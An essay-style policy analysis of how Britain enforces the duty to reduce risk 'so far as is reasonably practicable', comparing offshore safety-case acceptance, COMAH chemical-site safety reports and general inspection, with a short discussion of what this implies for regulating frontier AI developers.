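# Approval before operation or enforcement after breach: how a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable could be enforced on AI developers

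## The duty and the ways of enforcing it

British law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer has done enough when the money, time or trouble needed for any further safety measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The phrase appears throughout the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the main statute on workplace safety in Great Britain, and Australian safety law uses it too. Engineers and regulators often call the same test ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Lawyers call this a general duty, or goal-setting regulation, because the law sets the goal and leaves the means to the company.

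A general duty can cover hazards that change faster than anyone can write detailed rules, which makes it a candidate for regulating advanced AI. Such a duty does not specify who checks compliance, or when. Britain enforces it in three ways. In some industries a company may not operate until a regulator has accepted its safety argument. In others the regulator receives and examines the argument but does not approve it. Everywhere else inspectors and courts enforce the duty directly, and the company files nothing in advance.

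### The test as a calculation

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case that a miner's widow brought against the state body that ran Britain's pits. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, and is excused only on showing a "gross disproportion" between the two. SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, notes that this was a personal-injury claim and that it predates the 1974 Act, under which a breach is a crime. But the older cases still shape how lawyers read the phrase in the Act, according to the law-sourcebook chapter *Reasonably practicable*. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes its definition from Asquith's words.

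As a formula, a company may leave a measure out only if

C > D × B

where C is the cost of the measure, B is the money value of the risk it removes, and D is the disproportion factor. With D equal to 1 this would be ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The duty sets D higher, so a company may have to pay for a measure whose costs exceed its benefits. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, describes this as a presumption that the measure goes in.

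British regulators publish no fixed value for D. The closest they come is *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's instructions to inspectors of major-hazard sites, which value a prevented death at about £1 million. D is at least 1, and possibly at least 2, where the risk is close to a level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. Between these points, inspectors use professional judgement.

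In an invented example, forklift trucks and people on foot share a warehouse loading bay. The chance of a death there is 1 in 2,000 a year, and a £20,000 steel barrier would cut it to 1 in 10,000. Over a 20-year life the barrier would prevent 0.008 deaths on average, worth £8,000 if preventing a death is valued at £1 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the barrier because it costs 2.5 times its benefit. Under the reasonable-practicability test, the company may refuse only if the cost exceeds the benefit by a large enough factor. It must install the barrier if that factor is 3, but not if it is 2. A raised walkway that removed the risk entirely would prevent 0.01 deaths over the same period and cost £150,000, which is 15 times its benefit, so the company could probably refuse to build it.

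The estimates of cost and risk matter as much as the factor. HSE expects companies to subtract from the cost anything they gain themselves. If the barrier also saved £4,000 in damaged stock, the ratio would fall to 2, and the instructions to inspectors suggest that a ratio that low calls for the measure even when the risk is already small. Errors in the accident rate can change the ratio far more. HSE accepts that estimates of how often an event will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the bay were ten times as dangerous as the company believed, the original ratio of 2.5 would fall to 0.25.

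The duty can require a company to spend heavily to prevent a catastrophe, even an unlikely one. HSE says that spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Suppose a life is valued at £1 million and the company must spend up to 10 times the value of the lives saved. It would then have to spend the £1 million if doing so removed at least a 1 in 1,500 chance of an explosion that kills 150 people.

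Inspectors seldom do these sums. In the great majority of cases they compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice, meaning standards that HSE has accepted as satisfying the law after discussion with employers, unions and others. A strict standard that a few companies have adopted does not count as good practice until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. If there is no relevant good practice, as may happen with a new technology, the company and the inspector have to weigh the risk against the sacrifice from first principles.

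### Why the duty does not enforce itself

The company holds nearly all the figures needed for the calculation. Its staff know how many near misses the bay has had, which alternatives the engineers considered and what the suppliers quoted. An outsider cannot easily tell a company that has never done the calculation from one that has done it honestly and found nothing more to do, so the test can be applied only when somebody makes the company show its working.

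Enforcement also depends on how much the regulator knows. Under HSE's instructions, the company has to show that its risks are low enough, and the regulator assesses its case. If neither can identify a further measure that looks reasonable at first sight, the risks count as ALARP. An inspector who does not understand the plant will not think of a measure the company has missed, so the company will pass.

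Britain's record before 1974 shows how weak safety law can be when inspectors rarely enforce it. *Safety and Health at Work* (Robens et al., 1972), the government-commissioned report that led to the 1974 Act, found that factory inspectors made some 300,000 visits in 1970 and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences, although inspectors said that almost every visit turned up several breaches. The average fine under the Factories Act was £40. The report also describes a London asbestos firm that inspectors visited many times between 1953 and 1968. They prosecuted it once, in 1964, and apparently never sought a court order to put the conditions right. In 1970, employees with asbestosis won very substantial damages.

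Part of the trouble was the small number of inspectors. In a House of Lords debate in January 1973, recorded in Hansard, one speaker cited the Chief Inspector of Factories, who had 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories (one for every 310) and had written that he could only be a watchdog. Those inspectors were mostly enforcing detailed rules, and a breach such as a missing machine guard is at least visible. A breach of a general duty can be harder to see, because it may be a failure to take a measure that nobody has thought of or costed.

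### Three models on one duty

All three British models rest on the same two sections of the 1974 Act. Section 2 protects a company's own workers, and section 3 protects anyone else its work puts at risk. HSE tells its major-hazard inspectors to apply the same approach to both, whether they are assessing a company's submission or enforcing the law on site.

An offshore oil or gas installation may not operate until HSE has accepted its safety case, a rule introduced after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Acceptance is the regulator's formal decision that the safety case meets the legal requirements. A large chemical site submits a safety report with much the same content, and the regulator replies with conclusions but does not issue a licence. An ordinary factory,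 shop or office also has the duty but does not have to submit a document for assessment.

| | Acceptance before operation | Report examined without approval | General duty with inspection and prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company must make its argument | Before it starts work | Before it starts work, with later revisions | When an inspector asks, or in court |
| Who judges it | The regulator's specialist assessors | The regulator's specialist assessors | An inspector first, then a tribunal or court |
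| What follows if it is poor | The company may not operate | The regulator gives critical conclusions; the site may run unless the regulator steps in | A notice to improve or stop, or a prosecution, often after someone has been hurt |

Official usage is looser than the table's. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* defines a permissioning regime as one in which an activity can start or continue only with the regulator's consent, licence or acceptance, but it also discusses safety reports under that heading. The models also overlap in practice, since an offshore operator with an accepted safety case is still inspected and can still be taken to court.

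The practical difference is clearest when a regulator is short of staff. Under an acceptance regime, a company has to wait for an assessor, whereas under a general duty it carries on without being inspected. An examined report falls somewhere between, because the company has at least had to write down its argument, and an official who reads it late can still act on it.

### Robens and the case for licensing selectively

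The split between these models owes a good deal to the Robens committee, which Barbara Castle, then employment secretary, appointed in May 1970. Ashton (2022), in *Reflections on Robens*, recounts that about 1,000 people a year were dying at work and half a million were being injured. Reported accidents had risen steadily through the first half of the 1960s.

The committee's first complaint was that there was "too much law". Nine groups of statutes had nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules beneath them, including 1902 regulations on making felt hats. A new regulation took an average of five years to go from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. The detailed rules also didn't address most causes of injury. When factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months in 1966, they could attribute only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches of a regulation.

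The Robens committee proposed that Parliament state the basic duties of employers and employees in one Act. Regulations would set objectives wherever practicable, and technical methods would go into codes that officials could revise quickly. Some legal experts objected that a statement of general duties would only restate the common law. The committee replied that few laymen knew the common law, and that a general duty would let an inspector look at a whole workplace instead of only the items covered by specific regulations.

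The committee had little faith in enforcement by the criminal courts, which it thought dealt more with past events than with the weaknesses behind them. It wanted prosecution only for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences that caused or could have caused serious injury, with much higher maximum fines. In all other cases, inspectors would issue notices on their own authority. An improvement notice would give an employer a fixed time to correct a fault. A prohibition notice would order the employer to stop the activity, immediately if the danger was imminent.

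Licensing was already an old method in 1972. Explosives factories, petroleum stores and nuclear installations all needed licences, and many witnesses wanted the system extended, some of them to every works manager in the country. The committee refused. Licensing criteria loose enough to fit many kinds of premises have little practical value, it argued, and running the system uses up staff. It also feared that companies would come to regard safety as the licensing authority's responsibility. Licensing should therefore be used "very selectively", mainly for high-hazard installations such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals and for especially hazardous work such as demolition. (Britain in the end chose safety reports for its large chemical sites, so the line does not fall quite where Robens drew it.)

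This reasoning depended partly on a disputable view about staffing. The committee called more frequent visits to hundreds of thousands of workplaces "manifestly impracticable". The Trades Union Congress had asked for more inspectors and heavier fines. Ashton cites the historian Chris Sirrs, who found that the committee quickly dismissed the request for more resources and relied heavily on the views of its sponsoring department. The committee's case for self-regulation was strongest for the many ordinary workplaces, and the committee itself made an exception for the most dangerous ones.

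The authorities took three more decades to set out a general policy on when that exception applies. In 2000 HSE published a discussion document, *Regulating Higher Hazards*, on its approach to the offshore, railway, chemical and nuclear industries. HSE's deputy director general, David Eves, said that it was not proposing a uniform legal framework for them, according to Personnel Today's *Views sought on hazardous sector rules*. Nuclear Engineering International reported that respondents asked for clearer reasons for decisions to impose permissioning, and that the Health and Safety Commission, which then set HSE's policy, drafted a statement to provide them. The Commission settled the final text in 2003, after a consultation that Brightmine's *HSC finalises permissioning principles for major risks* mentions.

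Under HSE's current criteria, permissioning, which makes a company wait for permission, is justified for work that involves significant hazard, risk or public concern. HSE gives two examples: a risk of multiple deaths from a single event or a linked series of events, and a risk of widespread and significant harm to human health. The criteria set no numerical threshold. Both examples depend on how bad the outcome could be, so an activity can qualify even if an accident is very unlikely. Public concern is a separate ground, which leaves room for political judgement.

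### Why the choice matters for frontier developers

Governments now face the same choice over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Bills before the US Congress range from a licence to a duty of care. Much of Robens's case against licensing is weaker for these companies, because the committee had in mind hundreds of thousands of workplaces with little in common, whereas frontier developers are few and do broadly similar work. An AI failure that killed many people would clearly fall within HSE's criteria, and a penalty imposed afterwards would come too late for them. But the committee's worry that a licence shifts responsibility onto the licensing authority applies to an AI company as much as to a chemical works. An acceptance regime would also need assessors who can tell a sound safety argument from a weak one, in a field with little of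 the settled good practice that decides most British cases. Regulators would often have to reason from first principles using figures that the developer holds, and the three models of enforcement give them very different leverage to get those figures.

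## Offshore oil and gas: no operation without an accepted safety case

Britain began requiring an accepted safety case for offshore oil and gas operations in response to the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked from a pump that workers had restarted after maintenance. The explosions and fire that followed destroyed the North Sea platform and killed 167 people. At the time the Department of Energy regulated offshore safety, mostly through detailed rules. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp argue in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* that those rules gave oil companies little incentive to study the risks of each platform.

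Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990, and the government accepted all 106 recommendations. It moved responsibility for offshore safety to HSE, and in 1992 it made the first safety case regulations. Owners had to submit a safety case for every existing installation by November 1993. After 30 November 1995, operating an installation without a safety case accepted by HSE was a crime.

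Some in the industry objected that requiring acceptance went further than the rules for chemical sites, which only had to send HSE certain information. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Barrell, the head of HSE's new offshore division, replied that it would be inconsistent to make a company demonstrate that its risks were as low as reasonably practicable and then not judge the demonstration. Barrell added that offshore workers needed the extra assurance because they are isolated and accidents can escalate quickly.

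New regulations in 2005 and 2015 kept this structure. The 2005 version no longer asked companies to demonstrate explicitly that risks were as low as reasonably practicable. Instead, they had to show that they would comply with all the relevant safety law. That law includes the general duty, so HSE maintained in *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, its 2006 guide for assessors and companies, that the standard had not dropped. The 2015 version implemented a European Union directive, modelled largely on the British regime, and extended the safety case to environmental damage. For oil and gas, HSE now shares the decision with the government department responsible for energy.

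### From design to operation

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) set out the current procedure. The regulator may shorten the notice periods.

| Stage | When the company must act | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Design notification for a new production platform | Early enough for the design to reflect comments made within three months | Comment, but not refuse |
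| Safety case | Six months before production starts, or three months before a mobile rig moves into place | Accept or refuse |
| Drilling a well | 21 days before work starts | Object, which blocks the work |
| Material change to the safety case | Usually three months before the change | Accept or refuse the revision |
| Thorough review | At least every five years | Read the summary and order a revision |

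The design stage exists because changes are cheapest before construction starts. The 1992 regulations required a full safety case at this point, but HSE found that some of the first 13 design cases arrived too late to affect the project, since a company cannot describe a platform in detail until it has largely designed it. The 2005 regulations therefore replaced the design case with a shorter, earlier notification. The regulator's comments on it are not binding, but a company that ignores them risks a refusal after the platform is installed.

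In the safety case, the company must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and how serious each one is, and taken or planned suitable measures. It must also show that its management system can keep it within the law and that it has arrangements for auditing that system. Under the assessment principles, the company must set out a range of possible further measures, analyse the safety benefit of each and judge which are reasonably practicable, showing the calculation described in the loading-bay example. It must also consult the workers' safety representatives and have an independent verifier examine the equipment and software on which safety depends.

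HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how HSE assessed the first safety cases. Assessors usually raised a concern informally and then, if it persisted, in a written "issue note". A level 1 note identified a problem that the company had to resolve before acceptance, and a level 2 note identified one that might prevent acceptance. A case manager made a recommendation, senior managers decided, and HSE told the company and the workers' representatives the outcome.

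A company can appeal to the Secretary of State against a refusal, but the refusal stands until the appeal ends, so delay hurts the company rather than the regulator. After accepting a safety case, the regulator can still order a revision, giving its reasons and allowing at least 28 days. If the revision is not good enough, the regulator can suspend the whole safety case, and the installation must then shut down. Breaking the regulations can bring up to two years in prison, a fine or both.

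The rules for wells are lighter. The company notifies the regulator of each well and may go ahead unless the regulator objects. A production platform may drill many wells, and requiring full acceptance for each one would overwhelm the assessors.

### What acceptance means

Acceptance means that the safety case contains the required information and makes a reasoned argument for health and safety. HSE's guidance to offshore inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, states that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe".

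Under the guidance, an assessor can find a safety case deficient if the management system seems unlikely to keep the company within the law, if the audit arrangements seem unlikely to work, or if the company has assessed its hazards so badly that decisions based on the assessment would be invalid. A case is also deficient if further risk-reduction measures are reasonably practicable, so the general duty is part of the test for acceptance. An assessor who can identify such a measure that the company has left out has grounds to withhold acceptance.

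But HSE also tells its staff that to "demonstrate" means to show, not to prove, and that they should use professional judgement "rather than extensive scrutiny". HSE can accept a safety case despite an existing breach of the law if the case includes a plan to fix it. Nobody checks the document against the platform before accepting it. Physical checks come from the company's verifier and from later inspections. The arrangement therefore depends on the company's honesty at the start and on inspectors finding out afterwards whether the description was true, which is why HSE treats a deliberately misleading safety case as a serious offence.

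### The duty to conform

Once the regulator has accepted a safety case, the company must follow the procedures and arrangements in it that may affect safety or the environment. Failing to do so is a crime. The company has a defence if following the procedure would have been worse for people's safety and there was no time to revise the safety case. It also has a defence if somebody else's breach caused the failure and it had taken all reasonable precautions.

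This duty leaves an inspector less to argue about. Under the general duty alone, an inspector and a company that disagree about how often to test the fire pumps have to argue about cost, risk and gross disproportion. If the company has committed to weekly tests in its accepted safety case, the inspector only has to find out whether the tests take place. The company has in effect written detailed rules for its own platform, and it can propose new ones when the technology changes, without waiting years for new regulations.

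In *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, Baily (1996), an HSE official, reported an early case of enforcement in which inspectors used their statutory powers to make a company keep a promise about passing on essential information on hazards. HSE tells inspectors to reserve such action for significant matters rather than oversights or minor details.

The duty gives companies a reason to make few promises or vague ones. An assessor can resist this by refusing a thin case, but only if the assessor knows what a good one would contain. Promises can also weaken after a case is accepted. HSE accepted many of the first safety cases based on improvement programmes that the companies had not finished. Within a year, according to Baily, the industry was cutting costs and reviewing whether some promised measures were still the best way to reduce risk, and inspectors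 had to assess complex technical arguments for the alternatives.

### Evidence from the first safety cases

HSE accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by the November 1995 deadline and refused none. This could mean that the assessors were lenient or that they settled every problem before the formal decision. HSE's procedure gave companies a chance to resolve issues before any refusal, and there is evidence of bargaining. By the end of March 1995 assessors had issued 13 level 1 notes and 575 level 2 notes. One floating platform had six mooring lines replaced. The owner of a drilling rig failed to show that its risks were tolerable, withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. HSE estimated that the larger changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each.

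Most notes had less effect. In a limited sample, about 10% led to tangible improvements in engineering or management. Another 45% led the company to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% led it to supply more information. HSE argued that the indirect effect may have been as large as the direct one, because companies prepare a submission more carefully when they expect an expert to read it. This is plausible, and some managers surveyed for the evaluation agreed, but nobody has measured the indirect effect.

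The timing gives more reason for doubt. By the end of March 1995, HSE had completed 92 of the 118 assessments it had planned to finish by then, and had formally accepted 89 safety cases. It accepted the other 136 in the eight months before the deadline. Refusing or delaying acceptance in those months would have shut down working oil platforms, so HSE had a strong incentive to accept a promise of improvement instead.

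HSE's best-known figure for the effect on safety, a 70% fall in risk, comes from 13 safety cases that contained enough data to compare risk before and after planned improvements. Across those installations, the expected number of deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms, which were undergoing major modification partly for commercial reasons, accounted for 82% of the reduction. The companies estimated the figures themselves, assuming they would finish the work. Baily later wrote that the regime had reduced average risk by about 70%, but HSE's evaluation claimed only a potential reduction and warned that the regulations were probably not its sole cause.

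Managers disagreed about what had driven the changes. Researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies for HSE, and nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 named the Cullen report as the main influence. Since the report had recommended the regulations, some companies were probably acting early on rules they knew were coming.

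The researchers also received 1,102 questionnaires from offshore workers, 72% of whom felt more confident because every installation would need an accepted safety case. However, almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote it. The Robens committee had feared that licensing would cause this confusion over responsibility.

HSE estimated that the regulations had cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, or roughly £5 million to £6 million per installation. Everything companies did in response to Cullen cost £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion. The operators' trade association put the cost of meeting the new offshore regulations at £5 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Complete Safety Improvements* (1995). HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, mostly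 from fewer ordinary accidents rather than from preventing another Piper Alpha.

### Longer trends

In a later test, Acheampong and colleagues studied hydrocarbon releases, which are leaks of oil or gas that can lead to a fire or explosion, in British waters from 1995 to 2011. They modelled the number of releases per installation, controlling for location, water depth, type and age. Releases fell by 3.2% a year, which was statistically significant. They attribute the decline to companies and the regulator working within the safety case regime.

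The data support a weaker conclusion. They begin after the regime did, so they can't show how the years before it compare. When the economists added the oil price to the same model, the estimated fall shrank to 0.8% a year and was no longer statistically significant. In a second model, adding the oil price increased the estimated fall to about 5% a year, but that estimate also lost statistical significance. The trend and the oil price are evidently hard to separate.

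The estimates for single years are more revealing. From 1996 to 2004 the release rate stayed within about 8% of its 1995 level, and by 2008 to 2010 it was around 40% lower. Most of the improvement therefore came more than a decade after the first safety cases. (The model also puts the 2011 rate at nearly five times the 1995 level, which does not fit the falling raw counts and suggests a fault in the data or the model for that year.)

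Deaths are even weaker evidence. No accident since Piper Alpha has killed as many offshore workers in British waters, but such disasters are too rare for this to prove much. Piper Alpha was the only one in the 23 years between 1965, when Britain's first offshore drilling rig collapsed, and 1988. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in the 38 years since would still be about one in five.

HSE's most recent full review relied on opinion. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, asked companies, safety representatives and HSE inspectors whether a safety case is the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. Of the 21 company respondents who answered, 20 agreed, as did 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors. HSE concluded that the regime had achieved its objective. The respondents knew the regime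 well, but nearly all of them had built their careers around it, and the survey did not measure accidents.

On this evidence, the regime probably forced operators to improve some dangerous old platforms in the early 1990s. We do not know how much of the later improvement it caused, or whether it would have worked as well if reports had been examined but had not needed formal acceptance.

### Australia's time limits

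Australia uses the same model. Its offshore regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), which is funded by industry levies, must accept a safety case before a facility may operate. The main difference is in how long the regulator has to decide. Australian regulations of 2009 gave it 90 days for a new safety case and 30 days for a revised one, although it could tell the operator that it needed longer. The British regulations require companies to submit early but set no deadline for the regulator's decision. In its guidance on the 2005 regulations, HSE told inspectors that it aimed to assess major modifications within the three-month notice period but had no legal obligation to do so.

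A deadline for deciding on a safety case protects companies from delays by an understaffed regulator. It can also push the regulator to accept a case it has not properly understood, unless the law lets the regulator pause the deadline or treats a missed deadline as a refusal.

### Paperwork, bias and the American objection

The industry has complained about paperwork since the regime began. Managers did so in 1995, and in 2019 companies told HSE that safety cases kept growing and were becoming harder to use, with one dismissing the safety case as a document "that few people read".

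The worst known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared for the Ministry of Defence. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who produced it had assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe, treated the work as a formality, and left a large share of the hazards open or unclassified.

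Defenders of the offshore regime can answer that the Nimrod had no equivalent of HSE. The ministry's own project team commissioned the safety case and signed it off, so no outside body had to accept it before the aircraft flew. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases. The review recommended making them shorter, having the people who use the equipment do more of the work, and renaming them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

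Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't, so they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases work better than other methods.

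An acceptance regime partly addresses the criticism of bias, because someone outside the company examines the safety case sceptically. The 588 issue notes show assessors doing this, and the assessment principles require companies to discuss measures they have not adopted. But the company frames the argument and chooses the data, and HSE does not ask for proof, so the protection depends on how much the assessor knows.

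Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, raised a similar objection in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011). After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that the United States adopt something like the British approach. Steinzor argued against this, partly because the approach relies on a capable and well-funded regulator, and the American agency responsible for offshore drilling was neither capable nor well funded.

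HSE's history supports the point about resources. Barrell reported that the government had pledged to raise the budget for offshore safety from £13 million in 1990–91 to £35 million in 1994–95. HSE's offshore division started in April 1991 with about 100 staff and had 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors. It was aiming for about 400 by 1994, or nearly two for each of the roughly 220 installations it oversaw. Australia shows that the acceptance model can work outside Britain, but the country too set up a specialist regulator and made the industry pay for it.

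## Chemical sites: a safety report that is examined but not approved

Britain has more high-hazard chemical sites than offshore installations, and it regulates them without formally accepting their safety reports. *Lessons Learned About Preparing COMAH Safety Reports* (Britton, 2003), written by an HSE official, counted over 350 sites in the more dangerous of two legal categories, compared with roughly 220 offshore installations. These sites included whisky warehouses, explosives sites and steelworks as well as chemical works. A site that is already running keeps operating while the regulator examines its safety report.

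The rules are in *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), usually called COMAH, which implement a European Union directive and replaced similar regulations from 1999. HSE enforces them jointly with the environment agency for England, Scotland or Wales. (At nuclear sites the Office for Nuclear Regulation takes HSE's place.)

### Two tiers and one duty

A site's tier depends on how much of each dangerous substance it is likely to hold at any one time. Ten tonnes of chlorine put it in the lower tier, and 25 tonnes put it in the upper. The thresholds for petrol are 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes. For methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal in 1984, 150 kilograms are enough for the upper tier. A company cannot avoid the rules by holding smaller amounts of several similar substances, because the regulations count each amount as a fraction of its threshold and add the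 fractions together. A total of 1 or more of the upper-tier thresholds puts the site in the upper tier. A site with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 100 tonnes of ammonia is therefore in the upper tier, because 15/25 + 100/200 = 1.1.

Operators in both tiers must notify the regulator, write a policy for preventing major accidents and run a management system to carry it out. Upper-tier operators must also prepare a safety report and an emergency plan for the site, and give the local authority the information it needs to plan for the surrounding area.

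Every operator must "take all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must demonstrate to the regulator that it has done so. Read literally, this would be stricter than reasonable practicability. But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, treated the two as equivalent, and SEPA's *All Measures Necessary* (2016), guidance on environmental harm, also uses the test of gross disproportion. HSE's guidance reduced the test to asking the operator what more it could do and why it had not done it. HSE thought that only a minority of operators could truthfully say there was nothing more they could do. Assessors could demand a larger disproportion factor if there was a hospital or a large number of children nearby.

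The same guidance left a large gap in a regime meant to prevent disasters. It distinguished the risk to any one person from "societal risk", the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. A plant may expose each of its neighbours to very little risk and still be capable of killing hundreds of them. HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce improvements justified only by societal risk. Instead, HSE asked operators to take the cheaper measures voluntarily.

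### When a company has to wait

An upper-tier safety report must demonstrate that the operator has put its accident-prevention policy into effect, identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them. It must also show that the plant's design, construction, operation and maintenance are safe and reliable enough, and that the operator has an emergency plan. Finally, it must contain enough information for decisions about what others may build nearby.

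The operator of a new site sends a report before construction and another before operation, leaving out anything it has already sent that is still valid. A site counts as new if it was built or opened on or after 1 June 2015, or if it has entered the upper tier since then because its stock of dangerous substances changed.

| Situation | What the company must send | Must it wait for the regulator's conclusions? |
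|---|---|---|
| Building a new upper-tier site | A safety report | Yes, before construction starts |
| Opening the site | A safety report, with any new information | Yes, before operation starts |
| Modifying a new site so that its stock of dangerous substances changes | A safety report | Yes, before the modification |
| Entering the upper tier for another reason, such as the reclassification of a chemical | A safety report within two years | No |
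| Modifying an older upper-tier site in a way that could significantly affect its major hazards | A revised report in advance | No |
| Five-year review | Any revisions | No |

A company may build a new chemical site even if the regulator's conclusions on its safety report are critical, although the regulator can later prohibit the site from opening. The company must wait for those conclusions before building, so a slow regulator delays a new chemical site just as it delays a new oil platform.

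### How assessors examine a report

HSE's *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides* lists nine subjects for which the regulator's internal manual has separate criteria, including accident prediction, process safety, human factors and emergency response. The manual's chapter on mechanical engineering, HSE's *Mechanical Engineering Aspects of Safety Report Assessment*, requires assessors to record each criterion as met, not met, not relevant or previously met. Assessors look, for example, for the design standards behind tanks and pipework, the likely causes of leaks and the operator's arrangements for maintaining critical equipment. They expect more detail from a refinery than from a simple chemical warehouse.

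Assessors mainly check whether the report's argument is complete. A criterion counts as met when the report describes everything relevant and provides the supporting information. According to HSE's *COMAH Safety reports*, assessors work from prima facie evidence, evidence that is good enough unless something contradicts it. The "previously met" option also lets an assessor rely on a colleague's conclusion about an earlier version of the report.

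Even so, HSE initially returned up to 30% of the first reports under the 1999 regulations for more work, according to Britton. Too many operators described what they did and asserted that it was enough, without linking their precautions to particular accidents or explaining why they had ruled out further measures. Operators were also reluctant to estimate how many people an accident might kill or injure, because the figures would go on a public register. Britton stressed that an operator's failure to make its case did not mean that its site was unsafe.

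In *Understanding COMAH*, a 2015 guide for operators, HSE commits to sending its conclusions on a new report within 12 months. For a revised report the target is four months, or six if the changes are substantial. HSE also says it tries to keep office-based assessment "to a minimum" so that inspectors can spend longer on site checking whether the report is accurate. The first inspection after a review should take place within six to nine months.

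Inspectors visit hazardous or badly run sites more often than others. Each year they send operators a draft inspection plan by the end of January and a final one by the end of March. The regulations bar the regulator from making inspections depend on receiving a report, and inspectors must check that any report matches site conditions. If they find an important breach, they must return within six months.

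The operator must review its safety report at least every five years. It must also review the report after a major accident, when new knowledge about the hazards justifies it, and before a modification that could significantly affect those hazards. If the operator finds nothing to revise, it only has to tell the regulator so in writing.

### The power to stop a site

The regulator must prohibit a site from operating if the operator's measures against major accidents are "seriously deficient". In judging this, it must take into account any serious failure by the operator to take action the regulator required after an inspection. The regulator may also prohibit operation if the operator has not submitted required information on time. The prohibition notice can cover all or part of the site and must give reasons. The operator can appeal to an employment tribunal.

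This reverses the offshore default, under which a platform stays shut if the operator's argument is weak or the assessor is late. In both cases, a working chemical site stays open unless the regulator finds a deficiency, decides that it is serious and is ready to defend that decision before a tribunal. The duty to prohibit operation depends on the measures at the site, so a poor report alone does not trigger it. HSE says a lack of proactive maintenance for critical equipment could be a serious deficiency, but it treats a failure to describe the plant's design standards as an omission from the report.

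COMAH also has no equivalent of the offshore duty to follow an accepted safety case. If a chemical company's report describes weekly pump tests and the company stops doing them, an inspector may still have to argue that the tests were a necessary measure.

The power is at least simple to use. Under HSE's *Delegated Authority* (2018), staff in the top three grades could sign conclusions and prohibitions for chemical sites, while only the top two could accept an offshore safety case. But it is unclear how often the regulator has prohibited a site from operating, so it is hard to judge how seriously operators take the threat.

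Ireland, which implements the same directive, uses language closer to that of an acceptance regime. The Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) allows inspectors to accept a report that meets the criteria, or to reject a seriously deficient one and require the operator to write another.

### Buncefield

The regime's most severe test came on 11 December 2005, when a series of explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, north of London, injured 43 people (law firm CMS, *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*). Nobody died, but the fire burned for several days. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025) puts the cost at over £1 billion, which makes it Britain's most expensive industrial accident. Fuel and firefighting foam polluted the groundwater.

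BTW Media gives the sequence of events, drawing on the official investigation. Petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at 18:50 the previous evening. At 03:05 the gauge display stopped following the rising level. A separate high-level switch should then have shut off the flow, but it was not working. *Buncefield why did it happen* (Brazier, 2011) notes that this left nothing to alert the control room. Petrol began escaping through the roof vents at about 05:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 06:01.

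The gauge had stuck repeatedly before that night. *Buncefield*, the 2011 report on the underlying causes by the regulator, the COMAH Competent Authority, also examined the depot's increased throughput and its control of incoming fuel. Staff had too little information and engineering support to manage the storage of that fuel, according to SHP's *Need to maintain operations outweighed safety, Buncefield report reveals*.

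Hertfordshire Oil Storage Limited (HOSL), the company responsible for the tank, had to file a safety report because it ran an upper-tier site. Britton wrote in 2003 that HSE had received all the reports due under the 1999 regulations, so the regulator had presumably held HOSL's report for at least two years.

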